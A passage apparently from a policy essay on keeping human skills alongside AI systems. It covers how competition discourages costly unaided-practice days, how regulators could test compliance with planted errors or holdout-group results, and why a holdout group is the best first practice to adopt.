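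Competition is a bigger obstacle for some practices than for others. Google and Facebook have voluntarily paid for long experiments because the results helped them keep users and earn more from advertising. In the example above, a firm that pays for unaided practice loses 8% of its output, while a rival that skips it looks just as safe until something goes wrong. Reactor operators and airlines don't face this problem with their minimum requirements, because the law imposes the same ones on their competitors.

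A legal minimum can also produce a lot of paperwork but little protection. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking for test results. For example, they could plant errors and count how many a bank's staff find on a day without AI, or ask a platform what its holdout group said about loneliness last year. Small firms might need to share the cost of such tests, and regulators would need staff who understand them.

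An organisation that can adopt only one practice at first should usually choose the holdout group, because later there will be no one left who has never used the system. It can start exit drills later, although by then everyone may have forgotten how to do the work without the system.
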